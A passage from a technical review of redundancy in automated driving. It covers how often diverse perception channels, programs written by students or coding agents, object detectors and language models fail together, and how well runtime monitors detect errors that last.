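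More generally, the shared cause produces most combined failures when it accounts for more than 2λτ of each channel's failures, which is twice the fraction of time that each channel is wrong. If each channel is wrong 0.01% of the time, the shared cause only has to account for more than 0.02% of its failures. So to estimate the rate of combined failures for a fairly reliable pair, an engineer needs to know the shared fraction much more accurately than the error duration.

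This also limits what a manufacturer can gain by improving each channel. If both channels fail a tenth as often, chance overlaps become 100 times rarer. But if the shared cause still accounts for 1% of failures, combined failures from that cause become only 10 times rarer.

Error duration still matters for shared failures. In the simplest case, the cause makes both channels' errors start and end together. The share of these failures that outlast the tolerance time is exp(−θ/τ). With a tolerance time of half a second, lengthening the errors from 0.1 to 5 seconds raises this share from 0.7% to 90%. This 134-fold increase is far smaller than the 900,000-fold increase for chance overlaps, because the second channel fails at the same time as the first rather than having to fail by chance while the first error lasts.

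A shared fraction of 1% may be optimistic for learned components. In one pair of networks that Doran and Reif tested on handwritten digits, both networks gave the same wrong digit in almost half of the more accurate network's errors. Channels with different sensors can also share influences, and Werling and colleagues give the example of radar and lidar detecting stationary objects. They consider fault trees useful for a first estimate but often insufficient for a detailed analysis, partly because fault trees have difficulty representing common causes. They therefore model the joint probability of all the uncertain quantities instead of multiplying separate probabilities.

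The layout of the computers involves a similar trade-off. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* finds that designs with a single control unit are more reliable, but designs with several units are more robust against common-cause failures because the units can differ.

A technique in the slides from CERN could be used to measure how many combined failures have a shared cause. When a particle passes through both detectors, their pulses coincide. To count only the accidental coincidences, the experimenter delays one detector's signal slightly. Pulses from the same particle then no longer line up, but random pulses overlap as often as before. Engineers could do the same with recorded driving by shifting one channel's error log by ten minutes and counting the overlaps again. If the original logs contain many more overlaps than the shifted ones, the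 channels share causes. The method would underestimate the effect of causes that last longer than the shift, such as an afternoon of fog, because both channels would still be in the fog ten minutes later.

### Driving on after the first failure

When one channel fails permanently, a self-driving car can stop or continue on the remaining channels. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for four designs of a car that drives on motorways without human supervision. In the model, failed parts never recover, and every car eventually ends in either a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe one.

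The voting design has three complete driving channels and follows the majority. The channel-wise design has a main system, a fallback system that can stop the car, and one monitor that checks both. The layer-wise design also has a main system and a fallback, but each has its own monitor. In the fourth design, AD-EYE, a supervisor sets driving limits for the main channel, and a fallback takes over if the main channel exceeds them.

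Drago and colleagues used the same failure rates for all four. Complex parts, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fail once in 100,000 hours, and simple parts, such as a voter, fail once in a million hours. They attributed 12.5% of the complex parts' failures to common causes, compared with 1% in the example above. When a complex part fails, it goes silent 70% of the time and gives wrong outputs 30% of the time. If no channel can control the stop, the car performs a stored emergency manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time.

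The voting design has an extra difficulty because its three channels use different software and can disagree even when all of them are working. If no majority forms, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre. Nobody knows how often this would happen, so Drago and colleagues tried three rates, from once in 10,000 hours to once in a million.

The table ranks the designs from best (1) to worst (6). The first ranking uses the probability of avoiding an unsafe state over periods of up to 35,000 hours, the second uses the probability that the car is still operating, and the last uses the probability that the car ends in a safe state if it keeps driving until it fails.

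| Design | Avoids an unsafe state | Still operating | Ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 1 | 3 | 4–6 |
| Channel-wise | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Voting, rare disagreement | 3 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5 | 1–2 | 4–6 |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The layer-wise design and the voting designs with less disagreement keep the car going after a first failure, so they score well for continued operation, but their safety declines faster over time. With one voting channel gone, two wrong channels can form a majority, or the car may end up following a single remaining channel that then fails. At the model's failure rates, the probability that one of two remaining channels fails is about 2% over another 1,000 hours, but only about 3 in 10 million if the car stops within a minute. The channel-wise design stops the car after any single failure,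 so its safety declines more steadily and eventually exceeds that of the voting design with rare disagreement.

Stopping also carries risk. In the model, a stop always succeeds if a working channel controls it, but the stored manoeuvre fails 15% of the time. The voting design with frequent disagreement often relies on the stored manoeuvre, so it has the worst safety record over the period studied, even though its channels can disagree without any part having failed. Drago and colleagues varied the manoeuvre's success rate between 75% and 95%, which affected AD-EYE and the channel-wise design most. A designer therefore has to make the stop itself dependable before stopping early improves safety.

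AD-EYE kept operating for longer, on average, when a larger share of failed parts gave wrong outputs instead of going silent. Drago and colleagues explain that nothing in this design checks whether the fallback's outputs are correct. The car stops if the fallback goes silent, but it may continue driving if the fallback is wrong. The average time to failure increases because the car keeps driving with this latent failure, even though it has lost its protection.

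Changing the common-cause share made almost no difference to how often each design ended safely. Every car ran without repair until it failed, so independent failures had unlimited time to accumulate. After about 19,000 hours, two parts with these failure rates are more likely to both be down because of independent failures than because of a shared one. At an average of 60 km/h, that is over a million kilometres, more than most cars ever drive. Shared causes would matter more over shorter periods or if technicians repaired the car regularly. A larger common-cause share also lengthened the average time before the car stopped, because one shared event replaces several separate failures, any of which could have stopped the car.

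The rankings are more useful than the exact values. The failure rates and other inputs are preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues have not checked the results against real cars. Their model also leaves out recovery and the delay before a car notices a fault. These assumptions fit a broken computer fairly well, but not a detector that misses a truck for two seconds and then works normally, which the model would treat as failed for the rest of the car's life.

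### When perception and driving policy fail on the same hazard

The 2025 model of road hazards by Popov and colleagues covers a different kind of combined failure, in which a car's perception overlooks a hazard for a few seconds and its driving policy, the part that decides how to respond, then does the wrong thing. A hazard is any situation in which the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. Popov and colleagues count safety monitors as part of the driving policy, so it can protect the car after perception has failed. But the two are not redundant channels, because the driving policy can cause an accident even when perception works. In the model, the driving policy fails more often when perception detects the hazard late, so the two failures are not independent.

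To isolate the combined failures, one experiment used a driving policy that never failed if perception detected the hazard on time. Perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000, and after a late detection the driving policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. At the higher rate, the probabilities of a serious accident and of a minor one within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, were each on the order of 0.01%. In another experiment, perception was perfect and the driving policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵. The probability of a serious accident was then 1.2%, and that of a minor one was slightly over 2%.

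Popov and colleagues then combined both kinds of failure in ten experiments. The results fell into two groups of almost identical curves, depending on whether the driving policy's failure rate after a timely detection was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. Hundredfold changes in the probability of overlooking a hazard and in the failure rate after a late detection made a negligible difference.

This follows from multiplying the numbers Popov and colleagues chose. In the worst case, perception misses one hazard in 10,000, and the driving policy then fails at a rate of 10⁻³. The combined failure rate is 10⁻⁷, which is 1% of what the driving policy contributes by failing at a rate of 10⁻⁵ when perception works. They see this as an example of defence in depth, the principle that several layers of protection should have to fail before an accident happens.

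The result depends heavily on how dangerous a late detection is. The failure rates appear to be per hour, like the model's other rates, but a hazard lasts only seconds. Even at the highest rate, a car that detects a hazard late and spends another 10 seconds in it therefore has only about a 3 in a million chance of an accident. That is plausible if the delay is usually well within the tolerance time, but far too low when the delay exceeds it.

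Suppose a car meets 100 such hazards an hour, overlooks one in 10,000, and detects 1% of the overlooked ones too late to avoid an accident. It would have an accident about once in 10,000 hours, roughly 30 times as often as in the experiment with perfect perception. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often a late detection leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values. They propose that manufacturers collect this data by recording how many hazards do and don't lead to accidents, but note that the estimate will be less certain if accidents are rarer.

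## Do separately trained components fail on the same inputs?

Two networks trained independently by different teams still tend to miss the same obstacles, because whatever makes an input hard for one network often makes it hard for the other. In experiments with student programs and object detectors, pairs failed together about 2 to 36 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Redundancy usually still helped, but much less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest.

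### Why difficult inputs defeat both channels

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate development does not produce independent failures. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a task. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of these programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on an input of difficulty θ with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

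probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure probability of a single program, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. An engineer who multiplies the two programs' failure probabilities gets E[θ]² and omits the variance. That is correct only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

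The argument does not depend on how the programs were made, so it applies to trained networks too. Suppose that, of all the networks that could be trained to detect obstacles, half fail on each input in a difficult 1%, and 0.5% fail on any other input. A single network then fails on about 1% of inputs, like each channel of the two-channel vehicle. Two networks both fail on about 0.25% of inputs, which is about 25 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

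The first network's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. About half of its failures occur on difficult inputs, and the second network also fails on half of those. So when one network has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is about 25%, rather than the 1% it would be if they failed independently.

Adding a third network and taking a majority vote here only halves the failure rate of a single network, to 0.51% of inputs. If the networks failed independently, the vote would fail on about 0.03%. The rate is higher because, on difficult inputs, a majority of the three networks is wrong as often as a single network.

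Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they made up distributions that seemed reasonable. In one, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. To bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, an engineer who assumed independence would calculate that 5 programs are enough, but 17 are needed.

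Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to fail on inputs where more than half of all possible programs would fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among seven programs was the most reliable, and each further pair of programs increased the probability of failure.

### Giving each channel different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different methods of development. An input then has two difficulties, θ₁ for programs developed by one method and θ₂ for programs developed by the other, and the formula becomes

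probability that both fail = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

The table applies this to the obstacle detectors. Each channel still has difficulty with 1% of inputs, but those inputs may now differ between the two channels.

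| Share of difficult inputs that both channels find difficult | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 25 times |
| 50% | 0.13% | 13 times |
| 10% | 0.03% | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | equal |
| 0% | 0.007% | 0.75 times |

Most of the benefit comes from reducing the overlap between the components' difficult inputs, but even a small remaining overlap is enough to invalidate a calculation that assumes independent failures. If a camera and a radar share 10% of their difficult inputs, they still fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

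Physical conditions, like difficult inputs, can make redundant components fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the theory to redundant hardware whose failure probability depends on its operating environment. For example, two identical lidars that work less well in fog will fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood shows that deliberately different components can avoid this problem and may in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

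Engineers can also lose diversity after achieving it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs fail in more similar ways. A company faces the same trade-off if it retrains both of its perception networks on every obstacle that either one has missed. Each network will probably miss fewer obstacles, but a larger share of those it still misses will be obstacles that neither team thought to collect examples of.

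### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification, and an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

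Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, compared with about two expected from their individual failure rates.

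About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle is 180 degrees when measured at the middle point, or zero when measured at an end point. More than one student forgot the zero case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

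The same mistake doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight tests made more than one of the programs fail.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this task, but they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises a later reply by Les Hatton, who argued that several programs can still be worth having even if they do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's counts support this. If three of the 27 programs are picked at random, at least two fail together on about 37 tests in a million, while an average program fails on about 702. A majority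 vote among the three is therefore about 19 times as reliable as an average program. If the programs failed independently, it would be more than 600 times as reliable.

These figures are averages, but a developer would not normally choose a program at random. Six of the students' programs had no failures, so a developer who could identify one of them would not have needed a vote. However, 200 tests had not been enough to distinguish these programs from the others.

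### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and had each write one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times that would be expected if they failed independently.

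Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

Using a different language or agent system made little difference to whether programs failed on the same tests. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least one test. Among pairs in different languages, 55% failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language. Among pairs from different agent systems, 55% did, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

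Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, counting a group as failed whenever at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This result is less impressive on closer inspection, although they consider it the strongest evidence so far that redundancy with coding agents is useful.

The published counts fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. These shared failures would then account for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures. Voting would reduce the 157 only to 131, because nearly a third of all groups contain at least two of the 18 programs. It would remove almost all of the other 230, but most of those came from one program that failed 10,469 times.

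About 68% of the groups had no failures, while most of the others failed on 419 tests, as many as a single program with the geometry mistake. None of the accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so choosing that agent would have improved reliability more than combining three agents at random.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve language models, none among the largest available, wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five programming languages. The researchers asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance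 would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, this rose to 72%.

A single program solved 88% of the problems completely, a vote among three programs solved 90%, and a vote among five solved 91%. For comparison, Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain that voting would have produced if the same programs had failed independently. The table shows the share of that gain that a vote among three programs achieved.

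| What varied between the programs | Same for all three | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Instructions | 41% | 44% |

Using different language models helped most, and rewording the instructions hardly helped. The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five, the most of any pair. A pair of weak models did worse with five programs than a single program would have. The most reliable pair solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the 98% GPT-OSS solved alone.

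Counting failed tests can also make programs look more diverse than they are. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which asks how values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same mistake. They checked only overall properties, such as the size of the grid, and not how the values were arranged. Such programs may fail on different inputs in a test but fail together on an input the test did not include.

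### Different detectors, cameras and sensors

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared two ways of adding redundancy to automated driving. The researchers drove a simulated car with five cameras through a virtual town and recorded 2,000 images with each camera. In one experiment, the same detector examined images from up to five cameras, mounted no more than 60 centimetres left or right of the centre. In the other, up to five different detectors examined the image from the centre camera. Nagao and Machida counted missed objects and false detections, and measured how often every detector or camera was wrong about the same object.

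| Number of cameras or detectors | One detector, more cameras | One camera, more detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Two different detectors on one camera performed as well as one detector on five cameras. Moving a camera slightly to the side changes which objects are hidden behind others, but the detector still has the weaknesses it acquired in training.

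Nagao and Machida also tested all pairs from a set of seven detectors. Readers can use their figures to calculate how often one detector's errors coincide with the other's, and compare that with the highest share of joint errors possible if the two failed independently.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | If independent, at most | Share of one detector's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
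| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 77% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% | 69% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |

Two members of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, shared about three-quarters of their errors. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, shared about a third and were the best pair. Nagao and Machida conclude that different designs cover each other's errors better. That was true on the whole, but the worst pair was SSD and YOLOv5n, which also come from different families. An engineer can't tell from the names of two designs how well they will cover each other's errors, and has to test the pair.

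All these percentages were calculated as if the system knew which detector was right. The benefit was smaller with actual voting rules. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. When they added detectors one at a time, the best score was 0.609, from a majority vote of four. RetinaNet, one of those four, scored 0.588 alone. Adding cameras lowered the score under majority voting, from 0.522 with one camera to 0.374 with five. The side cameras were individually less accurate in this test, partly because objects appear in slightly different positions in their images than in the centre camera's.

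This experiment used only cameras, so it gives no figure for a camera paired with a lidar or radar, the combination that matters most in practice. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports one relevant case from tests with a self-driving golf cart. The cart used a camera to detect people and vehicles, and a lidar monitor to stop it for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or misjudged its distance. When the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there, both sensors had missed it, even though they work on different physical principles. The fault had not appeared when the same tests ran in a purely virtual environment.

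Using different sensors helps only if the difference in what they measure matters for the task. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) illustrate this in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained eight models of the same type to predict house prices in California, withholding a different piece of information from each. Models that lacked minor information, such as the age of the houses or the number of rooms, made strongly correlated errors because they all relied on location and income. Withholding location or income changed a model's errors more.

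In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained different types of model on the same data. For house prices, three types of model had error correlations above 0.7, where 1 would mean the errors always rise and fall together. Part of this correlation comes from the sale prices rather than the models. If a house sold for an unusually high price because of a quarrel between two buyers, every model will underestimate its price. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the errors of two convolutional networks, the type of model most often used for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of simpler models.

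It is much less clear how much separate training data help. None of these experiments trained the same detector on two separate sets of data and counted the errors that both copies made. Li and colleagues come closest. They studied networks that started from the same foundation model, a large network trained in advance for general use, and were then trained further on different data for different tasks. Foundation models that gave a high error rate on one image task tended to give high error rates on the others too. Separate data at the last stage of training therefore do not remove what the channels inherit from a shared foundation model. But this experiment compared average error rates on different tasks, so it can't show whether two such networks would miss the same pedestrian.

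### When both give the same wrong answer

A comparison of two channels catches a shared failure only if their wrong answers differ. If both misread a speed limit of 80 as 60, the car drives on with the wrong limit. With three channels, two identical wrong answers outvote the correct one, while three different answers leave the vote undecided. Eckhardt and Lee counted both cases as failures because they were considering systems with no safe state to fall back on.

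For a yes-or-no output, the difference disappears. Two channels that both miss an obstacle necessarily give the same wrong answer, "no obstacle".

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The study used two public collections of model answers, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models were wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

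In the obstacle detector example, both networks fail on 0.25% of inputs. If they had to name the obstacle and chose the same wrong name on 60% of those inputs, comparing their outputs would miss the error on 0.15% of all inputs and flag the other 0.10%.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models choose the same wrong option. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, a shared company raised it by only 2.2 points. Buying models from two developers is therefore a fairly weak form of diversity. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

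Accuracy mattered more on HELM. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often, even after controlling for whether the same company made both. This is a problem for redundancy because a safety engineer would naturally choose the most accurate models available. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The results can both be correct because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had failed, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often both programs failed the same test.

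Some of the agreement may also reflect mistakes in the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 language models had answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they probably make up a larger share of the apparent errors of very accurate models, which would make those models look more alike than they are.

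A monitor can also miss a wrong answer if it produces the same one. Kim and colleagues had one language model judge the answers of others by comparing them with its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company. The detection coverage of a monitor in a safety system therefore depends on which channel it monitors, and it may catch most of one network's errors but far fewer of another's.

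In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote was less accurate because the models often made identical mistakes. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. If the errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a correct majority on 95% of questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting provides no way to identify that model.

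### Errors that both channels share over time

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that each input is independent of the one before it. Knight and Leveson's random tests were meant to represent unusual events, which in real use might be ten minutes and hundreds of routine radar scans apart. Nagao and Machida recorded their images during a drive, but scored each image separately. These experiments measure how often two channels are wrong together, but not how long this lasts.

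Persistent errors can make it far more likely that both channels fail for the whole tolerance time. In the example of the obstacle detectors, each channel fails on half of the difficult inputs, and we can assume a tolerance time of ten outputs. If each network misses the obstacle in a random half of the pictures, both miss all ten in about one difficult scene in a million. If instead half of all networks recognise the obstacle in every picture and the other half never do, both channels miss all ten in one difficult scene out of four. In a test on single pictures, both channels would fail together on 0.25% of inputs in either case.

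Real detectors will usually fall between these extremes, depending on where their failure regions lie. Suppose the detector that misses a white van at 20 to 30 metres works alongside a lidar network that misses it at 25 to 40 metres. Both are wrong between 25 and 30 metres. If the van is parked, a car approaching at 60 km/h crosses this zone in 0.3 seconds, which is within the tolerance time, but if the van is moving and the car follows it at 27 metres, the shared error lasts until the distance changes. To find out how often shared errors last too long, engineers would have to run both channels on the same continuous recordings and note when each shared error begins and ends.

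One way to handle lasting errors is to count failures per encounter, as Werling and colleagues do for brief situations. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the theory by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), defines a "demand" as everything that happens from the moment a safety system has to respond, including changes in temperature and pressure. A channel either handles the whole demand or fails on it, so a lasting error counts as one failure. The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller then apply to demands instead of inputs.

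Littlewood and colleagues use the example of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Demands on this system are probably months apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. But a car may meet dozens of vehicles during one drive through fog, and if both channels fail at one encounter because of the fog, they are likely to fail at the next.

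## How well can a system notice and end a lasting error?

An error that would otherwise last an hour can end within a second if one of the system's own checks detects it and the system has something better to act on. Ending errors quickly also makes combined failures rarer, because their rate grows with how long each channel's errors last. The benefit of these checks depends mostly on the errors they miss.

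### Detection coverage and delay

Suppose a channel's errors last τ on average when nothing interrupts them. The system's checks detect a share c of these errors (the detection coverage) and end each one after a delay d. The average error duration is then about

(1 − c)τ + cd

If τ is one hour, the coverage c is 99% and the delay d is one second, the average duration is about 37 seconds. The undetected 1% of errors account for 36 of those seconds. Reducing the delay to a tenth of a second would therefore shorten the average by less than a second, while raising the coverage to 99.9% would cut it to 4.6 seconds.

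| Detection coverage | Average error duration |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 4.6 seconds |
| 99.99% | 1.4 seconds |

The delay matters more when the error could cause an accident by itself. If both channels of the two-channel vehicle miss an obstacle and the tolerance time is half a second, an alarm after one second is too late. If only the camera channel misses the obstacle, the lidar channel triggers the brakes, and the same alarm leaves plenty of time to deal with the camera channel before the lidar channel also goes wrong.

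The formula assumes that the checks detect long errors as reliably as short ones. Suppose 90% of a channel's errors end by themselves after a second and the other 10% last an hour. If the checks miss 1% of each kind, errors last 4.6 seconds on average. If the checks still miss 1% of all errors, but every missed error is a long one, the average is 37 seconds. Burton therefore wants engineers to demonstrate coverage separately for each class of error (*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, 2022). Burton expects that consecutive errors may be harder to detect than sporadic ones, and that some classes, such as missed objects, may have no effective check during operation.

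### Comparing the channels

Comparing two channels can reveal only the errors they don't share. In Nagao and Machida's tests of object detectors, even in the best pair, one detector shared 36% of its errors with the other. If those shared errors are identical, as they are when both detectors miss an object, a comparison can detect at most 64% of that detector's errors. Even if every detected error ended immediately, errors that would naturally last an hour would still last almost 22 minutes on average.

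Hanselaar and colleagues used simulations to measure how much this matters for the Safety Shell, their design in which an arbiter cross-checks the channels. They inserted errors that lasted for the whole run and repeated each test at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Inserted error | Single channel, no checks | Two channels, one wrong | Two channels, both wrong | Three channels, two wrong |
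|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of another car's path | 78% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Missed object | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Object in the wrong place | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dangerous path planned | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The arbiter prevented a collision even when both channels planned a dangerous path, because both pictures contained the obstacle and the path failed the check. But it had nothing to compare the pictures with when both were wrong in the same way. Adding a third channel prevented every collision, but the experimenters had kept that channel free of errors. A real third channel would sometimes miss the same pedestrian as the other two, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for estimating how often.

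A comparison also needs a way to ignore harmless differences. *Connected Dependability Cage* describes a monitor that compares the objects reported by a camera network and a lidar network, but only inside a zone around the car. The zone's size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not raise an alarm. The developers tried the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with a box showing a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera network reported a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

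Stopping was a reasonable response to a box on the road, whichever network was right, so the test shows little about how the monitor handles disagreements that don't matter. The developers report no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Checking outputs against physical limits

Some checks need no second perception system. A pedestrian can't jump two metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so an output that shows this must be wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines a plausibility check of this kind with a simple lidar check. The plausibility check compares each object's movement with limits on acceleration, braking and turning, and predicts where the object should be at the next reading.

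The lidar check divides the area around the car into half-metre squares and marks the squares where the laser hits something above the ground. If a marked square doesn't belong to any object on the main system's list, the main system may have missed something. If a listed object covers no marked squares, that object may not exist. Buerkle and colleagues took correct lists of objects from a simulator, inserted errors of different sizes, and recorded how large an error had to be for each check to detect it reliably.

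| Error and check | Brief error | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, plausibility check | From 0.4 m | Not detected |
| Position, lidar check | From 0.7 m | From 0.7 m |
| Speed, plausibility check | From 2 m/s | From 6 m/s |
| Speed, lidar check | Not detected | Not detected |

The plausibility check detects changes, so it works best on errors that come and go. If a car's reported speed jumps by 2 m/s within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 20 m/s², far above the check's limit of 7 m/s². A reported speed that is always 3 m/s too high produces no jump, and the car is only 30 centimetres from its predicted position at the next reading, which measurement noise can easily explain. Buerkle and colleagues consider speed errors of about 3 m/s typically dangerous, so the monitor can miss a dangerous error for its entire duration.

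The lidar check compares the list with a new measurement each time, so it detects lasting position errors as well as brief ones. It is weak at detecting errors that make an object seem closer than it is, but these errors usually make the car more cautious. On real recordings, it detected about 90% of large position errors. Most of the misses occurred because something hid the object from the lidar.

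The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. A car that checks 30 objects ten times a second makes 300 checks a second, so if the rate applies to each check of each object, 0.5% would mean an average of 1.5 false alarms a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these but make detection slower.

A check can also apply a rule to a whole sequence of outputs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote such a rule for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector must report a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It broke the rule in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and a monitor detected 29 of the 31. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian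 it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

In 100 ordinary runs the monitor raised no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% of runs. Both failures it missed involved a pedestrian whom the detector had confidently labelled as something else, such as a statue. A wrong label that stays the same breaks no consistency rule. Yang and Wang propose another rule that forbids the label "statue" for anything that is really a pedestrian. A car on the road could not apply this rule without an independent source of information about what is really a pedestrian.

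### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

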